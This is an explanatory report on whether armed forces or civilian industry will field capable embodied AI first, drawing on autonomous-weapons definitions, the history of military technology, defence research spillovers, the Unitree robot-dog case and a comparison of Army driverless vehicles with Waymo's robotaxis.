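# Will militaries gain embodied AI before civilian sectors do?

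## What would it mean for a military to get embodied AI first?

Embodied AI is artificial intelligence that senses the physical world and acts in it through a machine. It takes in camera images, distances and forces, and its output turns a rotor, a wheel or a finger joint. Engineers have built such machines for decades and called the work robotics. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, admit that the newer name is partly a marketing device. But large neural networks of the kind behind chatbots now control some robots, and both armies and companies are spending heavily to put these robots to work. Some people expect armed forces to have embodied AI first. Whether they are right depends a good deal on how we define "having" it and "first".

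The pilot of a small attack drone flies it by live video and marks a vehicle on the screen. Software then follows that vehicle in the camera image and steers the drone into it, even if jamming cuts the link to the pilot. Engineers call this last part of the flight terminal guidance, and it requires the drone to hit one target once. A driverless taxi, such as those Waymo runs, has a longer job. It must carry a passenger across a city without hitting anything, while coping with cyclists, roadworks and other obstacles. A humanoid robot that handles objects, such as Tesla's Optimus, has to touch things all day without breaking them. To pick up a mug, it must find the mug, grip it firmly enough to hold it, and adjust when it slips.

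*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026), a textbook that grew out of a Stanford course, describes such machines as repeating a cycle of seeing, thinking and acting. The robot turns sensor signals into a picture of its surroundings, combines those pictures over time to estimate where it is, chooses what to do, and converts the choice into motion. The motion changes what the sensors pick up next. The parts run at different speeds. Each second, the flight controller in the textbook's example of a four-rotor drone issues about 200 corrections, the object detector handles about 30 camera frames, the planner draws ten new paths, and the 3D map refreshes about twice.

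### How much the machine does by itself

Autonomy is the ability to carry out a function, such as steering or choosing a target, without a human directing it at that moment. A robot can have none, as in teleoperation, where a human at a distance makes the decisions and the robot carries them out. Most of the drone war in Ukraine still works this way, so although drones fly roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides, the war has so far involved relatively little embodied AI. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, reports that a single hit by a drone that its pilot flies through a video feed takes three to six people. They include a pilot, someone watching the sensor and jamming feeds, an engineer who prepares the payload and a commander who decides to strike.

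Software can also take over individual functions while people keep the rest. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2021), another Washington think tank, lists several steps of an attack that a machine can perform separately: finding and tracking possible targets, pointing them out to an operator, ranking the ones the operator selects, timing the shot, and homing in on the target. CSIS reports that target recognition and help with navigation are already routine in Ukraine.

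A driverless taxi handles a whole task autonomously once a passenger gives it a destination. The military equivalent would be a drone that receives a goal, plans its route, navigates without GPS, finds the target and chooses how to strike it. Perlo and colleagues wrote in 2025 that fully autonomous robots were not yet in wide use in combat. In 2026, CSIS wrote that nobody had fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone, though Russia had come closest with the V2U. Later in the same analysis, however, CSIS describes Russia as "already fielding fully autonomous systems", which is hard to reconcile with that claim. Perhaps the V2U can perform the whole sequence, but not yet reliably.

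The US military has its own vocabulary, which is narrower than the engineers'. In the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the policy known as Directive 3000.09, an autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, after someone has switched it on, is able to choose targets and attack them with no further input from an operator. The category still applies if an operator is watching and able to stop the attack. A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only the individual targets, or the "specific target groups", that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific target group. All tanks of a certain model are not. Terminal guidance falls on the semi-autonomous side as long as the operator keeps the decision about what to hit. (In June 2026 the White House ordered an update of the directive within 90 days; these are the 2023 definitions.)

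*The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 article in the law and security policy journal Just Security, discusses some examples. In Operation Spiderweb, the Ukrainian raid on Russian airfields in June 2025, operators picked the final targets on their screens, but each drone could correct its path after losing the radio signal. Those drones fit the semi-autonomous category fairly well. It is harder to classify a swarm that a brigade sends against a tank formation that scouts saw twenty minutes earlier. If the tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives, it is unclear whether drones that search for them one by one are still attacking the group a human selected.

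These categories depend mainly on the operator's role in choosing and attacking targets, rather than on technical sophistication, according to the Congressional Research Service, which does research for the US Congress. In the early 1990s, Israel's Harpy drone could find and destroy enemy radar transmitters on its own, and according to Just Security it arguably met the US definition of an autonomous weapon, though it only had to home in on a radio signal. A driverless taxi does much harder work but falls outside the definition because it is not a weapon. A sophisticated weapon may fall outside it too if a person makes the decision to strike. The American weapons company Anduril markets its Altius drones as able to fly a whole mission under supervision, but its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes that decision. A count of the autonomous weapons in service could therefore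 overstate or understate how advanced military robotics is.

### How robots learn

For most of the history of robotics, engineers programmed robots' behaviour by hand. *Foundation Models in Robotics* (Psiris, Argyriou and colleagues, 2026) describes the classical method, in which engineers write equations that predict how the machine will move, then design a controller around them. This works well on a production line, where conditions are predictable, but each new task needs new programming. Robots that have to cope with disorder increasingly learn from data instead. Developers train them using three main methods, which they often combine.

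In imitation learning, a person demonstrates the task, usually by teleoperating the robot. Each recording pairs the sensor readings with what the person did next, and developers train a neural network to predict the action from the readings. The weakness of this method is that errors compound. Suppose the network makes one mistake per thousand steps and the task takes a hundred steps. If it recovers immediately from every mistake, it averages 0.1 mistakes per attempt. But a mistake may put the robot in a situation that no demonstrator recorded. If the network then errs at every remaining step, the average rises to about five. In that worst case, the expected number of mistakes grows roughly with the square of the task's length. This is why good demonstrations include recoveries from mistakes, and why developers want so many demonstrations.

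Reinforcement learning can train a robot without a demonstrator. The program tries actions and receives numerical rewards, such as points for forward speed and a penalty for falling over. It looks for the policy, or way of choosing actions, that maximises the expected sum of γᵗrₜ, where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, a number slightly below one, makes later rewards count for less. Trial and error wrecks real robots, so developers usually run it in simulation, with many copies practising in parallel. When they move the result into a real machine, they face what Perlo and colleagues call the "reality gap", because real floors are more slippery than simulated ones, motors lag and cameras blur. Developers narrow the gap by randomly varying friction, weight and sensor noise during training. A simulated crash does equally little harm to an army and a company, so the more a robot learns in simulation,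 the less advantage there is in tolerating real crashes.

A robot foundation model is a large model trained on broad data, including robot data, that can perform many tasks or control many machines. The leading kind, the vision-language-action model, takes in camera images and an instruction such as "put the cup in the sink" and outputs movements. It predicts the next small unit of action from what came before, much as a chatbot predicts the next piece of text. According to Psiris and colleagues, between 2018 and 2021 researchers used language and vision models only to help a robot interpret its surroundings and instructions, while a separate, hand-built controller moved it. From about 2022, researchers began training single models that also produce the actions. Because such a model has also learned from text and pictures on the web, it may recognise an object that no robot in its training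 data ever handled. These models run slowly and need a lot of computation, which is a problem for a flight controller that needs 200 corrections a second. Robot data to train them is also scarce.

### Four senses of "first"

The history of headsets shows how many answers the question "who was first?" can have. Boland (2025), summarising a talk by Palmer Luckey, who founded the headset maker Oculus and later co-founded Anduril, gives this sequence: American defence money paid for the early work on virtual and augmented reality, consumer and business markets then advanced it, and Luckey now wants to bring it back to soldiers. The military was first, or consumers were, depending on what one counts. For robots it helps to keep four things apart:

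- First to fund: who paid for the research before a usable product existed.
- First to demonstrate: who built a machine that did the task at least once, in a trial or in front of witnesses.
- First in routine use: whose ordinary users, as opposed to the developers, rely on the machine for everyday work.
- More capable on the same task: whose machines do a given job better at a given date, under comparable conditions.

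A military could lead in demonstrations, routine use or capability without leading in the others. An army could use a crude robot every day while a company keeps a far better one in its laboratory. Demonstrations are poor evidence of who leads, because companies choose which videos to publish and armies can keep their trials secret. Routine use is easier to check, provided one says how much autonomy the machine has. Without that condition, Ukraine's piloted drones would already count as a military lead. Capability is the hardest to compare, because a drone that hits a tank and a robot that folds shirts have no task in common. But soldiers and civilians both need machines that can cross unfamiliar ground, carry supplies or find a way through a building.

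### The argument for a military lead

The argument that armed forces will get embodied AI first has two premises and a conclusion.

1. A military can compel data collection. It can order people to wear cameras, teleoperate robots and repeat a task as often as the developers like, where a company has to pay or persuade them.
2. A military can accept risk in testing. It can send out an unreliable machine and lose it, or even see it hurt someone, where the same failure would bring a company lawsuits, regulators and lost customers.
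3. Therefore a military will have capable embodied AI before civilian sectors do.

Even if both premises are true, the conclusion depends on three further conditions. A lack of data and freedom to test must be holding robots back more than a lack of chips, engineers, money or better algorithms. The data soldiers can produce must suit the tasks in question. And the advantage must stay inside the military for a while, which is doubtful if the army buys its software from firms that also sell to everyone else.

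Luckey holds something close to the conclusion, though about headsets. In *Turning Soldiers into Superheroes*, a post from February 2025, he wrote that since his teens he had expected "a headset on every soldier" long before there was one on every civilian. Anduril had just taken charge of the US Army's headset programme, so he had a commercial interest in the forecast. He also wants soldiers to direct robots through the headsets. But the reasons he gives in the post are that headsets would make soldiers more capable and that better training would save lives, since the United States loses more troops in training than in combat. He does not appeal to compelled data or to risky tests. The forecast is also easier to fulfil than it sounds, because an army can issue equipment to all its members, whereas some civilians will never want a headset at any price. Every soldier could have one before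 every civilian did, even if civilians owned far more headsets, and better ones.

CSIS more directly addresses the premises about the supply of data and the tolerance for risk. It argues that Russia is learning from every engagement, free of the ethical and regulatory limits that bind Western forces, and that the United States should use its own training grounds and exercises to gain experience at scale. But it compares one military with another. This gives a reason to think Russia could overtake the United States in autonomous weapons, and leaves open whether either military will overtake civilian companies, such as taxi companies, in embodied AI.

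### The case for a civilian lead

Those who expect civilians to lead point to the size of the market. A company that serves warehouses, households and taxi riders can spread its development costs over far more robots than most armies will buy. Each robot can also record data while doing paid work, so nobody has to arrange data collection separately. The broad data used to train robot foundation models is largely civilian too, since it comes from the internet.

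They also expect companies to improve their products faster, and the Pentagon's own complaints support this. *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (Oliverio, 2026) reported in September that the new Autonomous Warfare Command is meant to deal with a buying system that cannot keep up with the technology. CSIS similarly complains that American military software planners begin with a grand concept and then spend years pushing it down to its intended users.

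Ukraine doesn't fit this side's argument well. Its battlefield software, Delta, began in 2016 as a digital map that volunteers drew for soldiers in the Donbas. It grew one application at a time in response to requests from units, much as a good software company's product would. Slow buying may be a habit of large peacetime bureaucracies, in which case a country at war could drop it.

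## Have armed forces usually had new technology first?

People who argue that military research benefits everyone have a standard set of examples, which *The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen, 2019) lists as jet engines, computers, radar, nuclear power, semiconductors, GPS and the internet. The list mixes technologies that armed forces used first with some that they only paid for, so it is weaker evidence than it seems for the forecast that soldiers will get capable robots first.

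The table covers five cases usually credited to the military and four usually credited to civilians. ARPANET is the network that grew into the internet. The dates mark first regular use, except for the aeroplane's civilian date, which marks its first flight.

| Technology | Who paid | First military use | First civilian use | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radar | British, German and US governments | 1938, British coastal stations | About 1946, merchant ships | Military ahead by 8 years |
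| Jet engine | Heinkel in Germany; private investors, then the Air Ministry, in Britain | 1944, German and British fighters | 1952, Comet airliner | Military ahead by 8 years |
| Electronic computer | British government and US Army | 1944, codebreaking with Colossus | 1951, US Census Bureau | Military ahead by 7 years |
| ARPANET | The Pentagon's research agency | By 1975, when a defence agency took over running it | 1969, university researchers | Civilians ahead by about 6 years |
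| GPS | US Defense Department | 1991, first large-scale use in war | About 1983, land surveyors | Civilians ahead by about 8 years |
| Aeroplane | The Wright brothers | 1909, US Army purchase | 1903, first flight | Civilians ahead by 6 years |
| Touchscreen smartphone | Phone and computer companies | About 2013, as US infantry equipment | 2007, iPhone | Civilians ahead by about 6 years |
| Consumer quadcopter | Companies such as Parrot and DJI | 2014, Ukrainian units and Islamic State | 2010, hobbyists | Civilians ahead by about 4 years |
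| Large language model chatbot | AI companies | 2024, US Air Force staff | 2022, ChatGPT | Civilians ahead by about 2 years |

The three military leads all come from the years around the Second World War. The war explains part of each gap, since hardly anyone was developing airliners or office computers before 1945. Civilians still had some of the ideas and paid for some of the work. In 1904 the German engineer Christian Hülsmeyer demonstrated a radio device that detected ships on the Rhine, but he found no buyers. Its manufacturer, Heinkel, paid for the first jet aircraft, which flew in August 1939.

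GPS is the least clear case, because civilians were the first to use it routinely but the military had the more accurate version. Surveyors used it before the full set of satellites was in orbit. When American troops went to the Gulf in 1990, they had so few military receivers that the Pentagon bought thousands of civilian ones. Until May 2000, the US government deliberately degraded the civilian signal, which left errors of up to about 100 metres.

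Whether armed forces or civilians had the aeroplane first depends on what one counts. The War Department was first to fund one, giving $50,000 to the scientist Samuel Langley, but his machine fell into the Potomac nine days before the Wrights, who were civilians, flew theirs. The Army bought its first aeroplane in 1909, five years before regular airline service began. The same is true of drones. Armed forces flew large reconnaissance drones for decades before hobbyists had quadcopters, but the cheap drones now widely used over Ukraine developed from toy quadcopters.

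Office workers had commercial language models before the military did, but their lead was short, and the military found a use for the models that no office has. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) describes the Maven Smart System, American targeting software in development since 2017. The system relied mainly on computer vision until the Pentagon recently added commercial language models. According to an official, computer vision had raised the number of targets processed from under 100 a day to 1,000, and Anthropic's Claude raised it to 5,000.

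### The first machines that hunted

Weapons were the first machines in regular service to locate something and act on it with nobody steering. Thermostats and ship autopilots corrected themselves long before 1940, but they only held a setting.

In May 1943 Allied aircraft began dropping an American torpedo, the Mark 24, on submerged U-boats. It had four underwater microphones around its body and a circuit that turned it towards the louder side, which led it to the submarine's propellers. Germany introduced an acoustic torpedo for use against ships the same year. A U-boat crew that fired one had to dive and keep quiet in case it turned back on them. The Allies soon learned to tow noisemakers behind their ships.

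Cruise missiles that the United States fielded in the early 1980s used the terrain below them to correct their course. An inertial navigation system estimates position by adding up accelerations, so small errors accumulate over a long flight. At chosen points on the route, the missile measured the height of the terrain and compared the measurements with a stored map. Its computer tried many possible position errors, picked the one that gave the smallest sum of absolute differences between the measured and mapped heights, and corrected the course. The method didn't work over water or flat desert, so planners had to route missiles over hills.

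The US Navy has used the Phalanx gun since 1980 to defend ships against missiles that may leave a crew only seconds to react. In automatic mode, its radar identifies threats by their speed and direction. The radar then tracks both the target and the gun's shells, and the computer adjusts the aim to bring the shells closer to the target. Israel's Harpy, a drone from the early 1990s, circles over an area until it detects a radar of a type stored in its memory, then dives into that radar.

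Engineers could build all this with circuits far weaker than a modern phone because the tasks were so narrow. Each target gave off or reflected one strong signal against a mostly empty sea or sky. The machine only had to steer or fire, for minutes at most, after a person had chosen the time and place. The navy could tolerate a miss, which lost it only a torpedo, but passengers would not tolerate similar failures in a taxi.

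The weapons failed in more complicated surroundings. In February 1991 the frigate *Jarrett* was sailing near the battleship *Missouri*, which had fired a cloud of metal strips to confuse an incoming missile. The frigate's Phalanx, in automatic mode, locked on to the cloud and hit the battleship with four rounds. Nobody was hurt. A city street contains far more things that could confuse a sensor than the Gulf did that night, which is why armies still don't have a machine that can cope with a street after eighty years of using homing weapons.

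Today's attack drones nonetheless developed from the older weapons. Steckler points out that American weapons had automatic target recognition, terminal guidance and backup navigation for decades before the current wave of AI. He argues that scale and cost have changed most. For example, a Ukrainian company, The Fourth Law, supplies guidance modules for $300 per drone.

### Does the advantage stay inside the military?

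A military can stay ahead only if the knowledge it pays for does not spread too quickly. Economists have studied how military research affects everyone else, but they usually measure spending, patents and jobs rather than who used an invention first.

Moretti and colleagues asked whether government research money replaces private research or encourages more of it. They used data on 26 industries in the rich countries of the OECD over 23 years, and on French firms from 1980 to 2015. Governments may favour industries that were about to grow anyway, which would make a simple comparison misleading. So the economists used changes in defence budgets, which tend to follow wars, elections and terrorist attacks. They multiplied each industry's fixed share of defence research money by the national change in the total. When a defence budget rises, aerospace gets a lot more money and textiles hardly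 any, for reasons that have little to do with how either industry is doing.

"The Intellectual Spoils of War?", by Enrico Moretti, Claudia Steinwender and John Van Reenen, found that a 10 percent increase in government-funded research leads to a 5 to 6 percent increase in privately funded research in the same industry. It estimates that American companies spend $85 billion more on research than they would if the government funded no defence research. The effect extends to other countries, so if the Pentagon puts more money into chemicals research, German chemical companies also do more research.

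The effect on productivity is much smaller. American defence research grew by a third after the attacks of September 2001, and the economists estimate that this added 0.005 percentage points to annual productivity growth. They caution that they did not compare defence research with other public research, so a civilian agency might have done as well with the money. The spillovers matter more than the productivity figure in determining who gets robots first. If public money draws private and foreign companies into the same field, the military is partly funding its own competitors. Critics of defence research counter that secrecy keeps much of it from spreading. That may well be true of stealth coatings, but it is less true of research that universities publish.

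Gross and Sampat (2023), in *America, Jump-Started*, studied the largest burst of such spending. The Office of Scientific Research and Development, which President Roosevelt set up in 1941, managed work on radar and the atomic bomb and gave the armed forces what they needed for the war. Using data on every invention the office funded, Gross and Sampat found that its money also started technology clusters across the United States, with more high-tech companies and jobs, and that civilian industry benefited until at least the 1970s. They attribute this to agglomeration, in which firms and skilled people move to places that already have many of them.

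### From spin-off to spin-on

Spin-off is when technology moves from military to civilian use, and spin-on is the reverse. Spin-off was natural when defence ministries paid for much of the world's research. American defence research fell from 36 percent of global research spending in 1960 to 3.1 percent in 2019, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Global Research and Development Landscape* (2021).

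US federal research spending more than doubled after inflation over those six decades, but business research grew to more than 15 times its 1960 level, and other countries' spending grew faster still. Federal funding still shrank relative to the economy, from a peak of 1.86 percent of GDP in 1964, according to NCSES, the US government's statistics centre for science and engineering.

The newest figures continue the trend. NCSES's *U.S. R&D Totaled $937 Billion in 2023* estimates that the country spent $993 billion on R&D in 2024, with business paying for about 75 percent and the federal government about 19 percent. Figures in the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding* (2026) imply about $92 billion for the Pentagon in fiscal year 2025, which is 48 percent of federal R&D funding and roughly 9 percent of all U.S. R&D spending.

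These averages hide differences between fields. Much of the growth in civilian federal research went to medicine, and War on the Rocks' *Who Pays for America's Research and Development?* (2026) notes that the Defense Department is still the dominant funder in engineering. Robotics is a branch of engineering, so a university laboratory that works on legged machines may depend on military grants even though companies far outspend the Pentagon overall.

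The Pentagon has responded by trying to attract technology that companies are already developing. In *Opening up Military Innovation*, Howell, Rathje and colleagues (2024) tested one such reform at the US Air Force. The Air Force has long run small research competitions with very specific topics, such as a replacement for silver paint on aircraft. After 2018 it also ran open competitions, in which firms could propose anything they thought the Air Force might need. Three evaluators scored each proposal, and proposals that scored above a cutoff won. Firms just above and just below the cutoff should be similar, so later differences between them are probably due to the award.

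The main comparison covered 2,283 firms that had never won such an award. Winning an open competition raised a firm's chance of a later military contract outside the programme by 11.4 percentage points, or 69 percent of the average rate. It also raised the chance of venture capital investment by 12 points and of a patent by 8.9 points. Winning a conventional competition improved none of these, though it made firms more likely to win further awards of the same kind. Anduril's first US government contract was an open award in 2019.

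This is decent evidence that armies get more out of companies when they let the companies suggest what to build. It is weaker evidence about robots, because the awards covered every sort of technology and a later contract does not prove that soldiers used the product. By asking companies what it might need, the air force also accepted that they know of technologies it does not.

### How US Army research led to a Chinese robot dog

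Legged robot development has already moved from military to commercial backing. The American company Boston Dynamics relied on US military research grants for its first few decades, Fortune (2025) reported. One result was a four-legged pack robot for the Marines, who shelved it in 2015 because it was too noisy. Boston Dynamics now belongs to the South Korean carmaker Hyundai.

The more revealing case is Unitree, a Chinese company that sells robot dogs and humanoids. *How US military funding propelled China's robot dogs* (Martina, 2026), a Reuters report published in August, traced the company's most successful designs to research that the US Army had paid for. Its sources were a former defence technology official and three leading researchers from the project.

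From 2010 to 2020 the Army Research Laboratory funded an alliance of universities, companies and government laboratories. Its main commercial partner was General Dynamics Land Systems, which makes the Abrams tank. In 2016 researchers at the University of Pennsylvania, including Gavin Kenneally, removed the heavy central gearboxes from a legged robot and put motors in its legs, which made the legs better at sensing the ground and reacting to it. They were building on work at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had funded. In 2019 the MIT laboratory presented Mini Cheetah, a small robot that could do a backflip.

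Ben Katz, who helped develop Mini Cheetah, described its actuators, the motor units that act as muscles, in a published master's thesis. Within six months he found Chinese copies for sale on AliExpress. He had decided against making the actuators himself because he thought there would be no market.

Wang Xingxing founded Unitree in 2016, the year of his master's thesis at Shanghai University. In the thesis, he cited both the MIT work and Kenneally's Army-funded paper, and named defence, security, family and education as possible uses. Katz told Martina that the dimensions of Unitree's Go series matched Mini Cheetah's almost "to the millimeter". Unitree says it developed its motors and controllers independently. Joao Ramos, who worked in the MIT laboratory at the same time as Katz, believes Unitree copied the shape and structure but credits it with the engineering that made mass production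 possible. Nobody accuses the company of theft, because the Americans had published their findings openly.

Unitree's Go2 robot dog went on sale in 2023 for $1,600. In 2025 the company sold more than 18,000 four-legged robots and 5,500 humanoids. *How China Trains Your Robot Dog* (Thorbecke, 2025) cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that Unitree accounts for about 70 percent of worldwide robot dog sales by volume. Kenneally founded Ghost Robotics, whose first customer was the command that oversees the Navy SEALs. Ghost Robotics has shipped about 1,000 robots, mostly to military and government customers, at $165,000 and up. Some of the robots' parts come from China.

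The technology then returned to military use, but in a different army. Chinese state television showed Go2 robots alongside troops and a modified Unitree B1 firing a mounted assault rifle. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *China's newest robotic wolf climbs rocks, and carries heavy loads* that an armed version of another Unitree model, the AS2-W, had appeared in joint military drills in Mongolia. Unitree insists that its robots are for civilian use and signed a pledge in 2022 against arming them. The Pentagon added the company to a list of Chinese military companies in June 2026.

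So the US military was the first to fund the work, university researchers with military funding were the first to demonstrate it, and a company selling mostly to civilians was the first to sell it at scale. It is less clear whether any army has benefited much from it. Martina notes that walking robots are not yet widespread on battlefields. A robot dog carrying a rifle isn't necessarily autonomous, since a soldier may be steering it and firing the rifle.

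### Do the old conditions still hold?

Famous successes are a poor sample for judging who usually had new technology first. The list that opens with radar leaves out the nuclear-powered bomber, on which the United States spent about $1 billion between 1946 and 1961 without ever flying an aircraft on nuclear power. The civilian-first cases in the table are famous successes too. A fair test would take a list of technologies compiled without knowing how each turned out, and count how many the armed forces had first. Without such a count, there isn't enough evidence to say that either armed forces or civilians "usually" came first.

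There is also better historical evidence that armed forces fund new technology early than that they use it first. Military money helped to start the internet, satellite navigation, legged robots and, through the DARPA races, driverless cars. Defence grants are therefore a good guide to where the next idea in robotics will come from. But the forecast here is about who will first have capable machines in service, and militaries have often paid for research without being the first to use the results.

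The clearest military leads arose when the state was almost the only customer. In the early 1960s the US government bought nearly every integrated circuit that American firms made, mainly for missiles and the Apollo programme. No defence ministry has that position in the market for robot dogs or humanoids today. Attack drones, however, still have almost no customers besides states. Russia and Ukraine each build millions of uncrewed machines a year, and civilians have no use for a drone that destroys itself on impact. The precedent of radar and the jet engine therefore supports a military lead in machines that find and hit targets, but it is weak evidence for one in robots that load trucks, which warehouses want as much as armies do.

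A large war could bring back some of the conditions of 1940. Steckler expects that a total war against an equal opponent would remove most obstacles to the US military's adoption of AI, including slow reviews and reluctant commanders, but not the industrial ones. To build autonomous drones in large numbers, the United States would need substitutes for Chinese components, which do not yet exist.

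## Why did driverless taxis arrive before driverless army vehicles?

Driverless vehicles are the closest thing to a controlled comparison between the military and civilian sectors, because both wanted a vehicle that could drive itself. The US military started about 25 years before Google did. Yet in late 2026 driverless taxis carry paying passengers in more than a dozen American metropolitan areas, while the US Army still has no self-driving supply truck in regular service. The comparison is imperfect because army vehicles, unlike taxis, may have to drive off-road and hide from an enemy.

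### The military's early start

In 1983 DARPA began a computing programme that included the Autonomous Land Vehicle, an eight-wheeled machine with a colour camera, a laser scanner and all its computers on board. DARPA wanted it to reach 80 km/h on roads by 1990, according to the National Research Council's *Technology Development for Army Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (2002). It averaged 3 km/h over a kilometre in 1985 and reached a top speed of 20 km/h two years later. In August 1987 it made the first autonomous cross-country drive that relied on sensors. It completed about three-quarters of such drives, travelling at 3.5 to 5 km/h, at most half the speed of a person driving a pickup truck.

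The vehicle was less capable than even these results suggest, because the engineers chose routes without obstacles under two or three feet high, which its sensors could not reliably detect. The software judged obstacles by their shape, so it could mistake a dense bush that the vehicle could have pushed through for something solid. Ditches were also a major problem. Roads were already much easier. In the same period, a team at the German armed forces' university in Munich reached 100 km/h by following the edges of an autobahn, though its system had no obstacle detection.

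In 2000 the U.S. Congress tried to hurry the Pentagon by setting a goal, in *Public Law 106–398*, the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2001, that a third of operational ground combat vehicles be unmanned by 2015. The goal was weaker than it sounds because remote-controlled vehicles counted, and "operational ground combat vehicles" meant only those that the Army bought through one programme, the Future Combat System. The Pentagon cancelled that programme in 2009, leaving no fleet for the goal to apply to. Heidi Shyu, then the Army's acquisition chief, said that robots had been useful against roadside bombs but that the target was "pretty aggressive" and had proved too expensive and too difficult, as Defense Daily reported in *Army UGVs Must Meet ‘Specific’ Roles, Official Says*.

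DARPA got more from offering prizes. Its longer-term aim was to replace the people who drove supply convoys and did other dangerous work. In the first Grand Challenge, on March 13, 2004, 15 vehicles set off on a 142-mile course across the Mojave Desert. None finished, the best covered 7.5 miles, and the $1 million prize went unclaimed (DARPA, 2014). DARPA held a second race 18 months later, and five vehicles completed a 132-mile course. Stanford University's car, Stanley, won $2 million by finishing in 6 hours and 53 minutes. In the 2007 Urban Challenge, vehicles had to obey traffic rules among other moving cars in a staged town. Six of the 11 teams finished, and Carnegie Mellon University's team won.

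The improvement from 7.5 miles to 132 did not solve driving in open country. Shortly before the 2005 start, DARPA gave each team a file of closely spaced GPS points marking the route. The cars mostly followed desert tracks from one point to the next, and nobody jammed the GPS signal.

### Convoys, combat vehicles and open country

The Army then tried an easier version of the convoy problem. In its Expedient Leader Follower programme, a soldier drove the first truck and typically nine robotic trucks followed. The driver chose the route and judged the road, so the other trucks only had to repeat the path at a safe distance. Army Times reported that soldiers at Fort Polk, Louisiana, rode along for at least 2,000 miles of unmanned driving over a few years. Their unit had received 60 of the systems by 2021, according to Breaking Defense (2023), but the Army closed the programme in 2023 without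 putting the technology into production.

The Army looked for commercial software instead. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that the Army expects the new programme to increase its truck companies' sustained throughput by half. The Army has since chosen Carnegie Robotics as its supplier and aims to give prototypes to a unit by the middle of fiscal year 2027, according to Defense Daily's *Army Picks Carnegie Robotics To Be Autonomy Provider For Heavy Logistics Trucks*. That would be about 23 years after the first Grand Challenge.

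The Army's Robotic Combat Vehicle had the harder job of scouting ahead of crewed armoured vehicles and guarding their flanks. Soldiers in other vehicles would control it remotely, and the Army hoped that better software would eventually let one operator handle several. The Congressional Research Service's *The Army’s Robotic Combat Vehicle (RCV) Program* (2025) describes how the plan kept changing. In 2019 the Army wanted three sizes, from an expendable scout of up to 10 tons to a 30-ton machine that could destroy any known enemy armoured vehicle. By 2023 it was concentrating on the light version, and in 2024 it switched to a single vehicle on a common chassis. After a software trial that June, an official said that "industry is nowhere near where people think in terms of off-road autonomy". Soldiers often had to step in. Companies complained that the Army was too attached to driving software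 it had developed itself.

Textron won the Army's Robotic Combat Vehicle competition in early 2025, but the Army stopped the programme that spring before awarding the contract. An Army source quoted in Breaking Defense's *Army to cancel planned Robotic Combat Vehicle award, pause howitzer competition* said the service did not want to depend on one supplier and pay almost $3 million per vehicle. The successor programme caps the price at $650,000 per vehicle, according to *From RCV to UGCRV the Army Resets Its Unmanned Ground Strategy*, a page from IDGA, a company that organises defence conferences.

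DARPA's own off-road programme, RACER, went better. It started in 2021, and its goal was to drive across rough country at least as fast as a human would (DARPA, 2022). The main advance is that the software predicts what lies on ground it cannot see, such as a track continuing beyond the crest of a hill, and drives more cautiously when the evidence is ambiguous. DARPA's *RACER’s finish line* (2026) reports that the software can drive any vehicle with the right sensors, without GPS or a mapped route, and that engineers can retrain it for new terrain in a day instead of weeks. In October 2025 Army engineers used a heavy RACER vehicle to demonstrate clearing a path through a minefield. The next month a cavalry regiment sent smaller ones on long-range reconnaissance during an exercise in California.

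DARPA describes these vehicles as travelling at "mission-relevant speeds" but gives no speeds or failure rates, so it is hard to tell whether they met the original goal. The Army Research Laboratory is similarly vague. In Mobility Engineering Technology's *How the US Army is Advancing Research in Robotics, AI and Autonomy*, a manager says the lab's robots can get through dense vegetation "at operational speeds".

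Orders for driverless military vehicles are only now beginning. In June 2026 the Marine Corps signed its first production contract for autonomous ground vehicles for air defence units, worth nearly $20 million (Williams, 2026, *Marine Corps inks first contract for autonomous ground vehicle production*). In October the Army ordered the creation of autonomous units, according to Aviation Week's *Debrief* (2026).

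### From the desert race to the taxi

Google built its self-driving car with engineers who had trained in the DARPA races, which the military paid for. Sebastian Thrun, who had led the Stanford team, ran the project when it started in 2009, and Chris Urmson came from the winning Carnegie Mellon team.

For years, an employee sat behind the wheel of every car the project tested on public roads, ready to take over, and engineers studied the takeovers to find the software's mistakes. The project became a separate company, Waymo, in 2016. Waymo began testing without anyone at the wheel in Arizona in 2017 and opened driverless rides to the general public there in October 2020, 11 years after the project began.

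By September 1, 2026, Waymo was running a commercial driverless service in 13 metropolitan areas. Waymo does not disclose the size of its fleet, but Bloomberg's estimates for all cities add up to more than 3,600 cars, including more than 1,200 in San Francisco, 900 in Los Angeles and 500 in Phoenix (cited in Herger, 2026, *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*). Within a week in late October, the company announced nearly 250 square miles of new territory (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

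The best operating figures come from California, where Waymo has to report to a regulator. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, analyses the returns for the third quarter of 2026. Waymo gave 1.53 million driverless rides in September, or about 357,000 a week, which was 50 percent more than a year earlier. But rides for the whole quarter fell 3 percent from the previous one, after Waymo kept its cars off freeways for more than two months. The cars drove 33.3 million miles in the quarter, 47.9 percent of them with no rider aboard.

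Waymo reported 201 collisions in the quarter, or 6.0 per million miles, the lowest rate in the seven quarters for which comparable figures exist. The regulator counts any contact, however slight, so this rate isn't comparable to police statistics for human drivers. Waymo's own researchers made a fairer comparison in 2025. They found that over 56.7 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 85 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had in the same areas.

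Driverless taxis still need human help. In the third quarter, Waymo's remote staff helped stopped cars in California 161,824 times, about once every 206 miles. Steckler notes that these helpers work in the United States and the Philippines and tell the car how to handle difficult situations. Between these episodes the car drives itself, unlike most Ukrainian ground robots, which depend on teleoperation.

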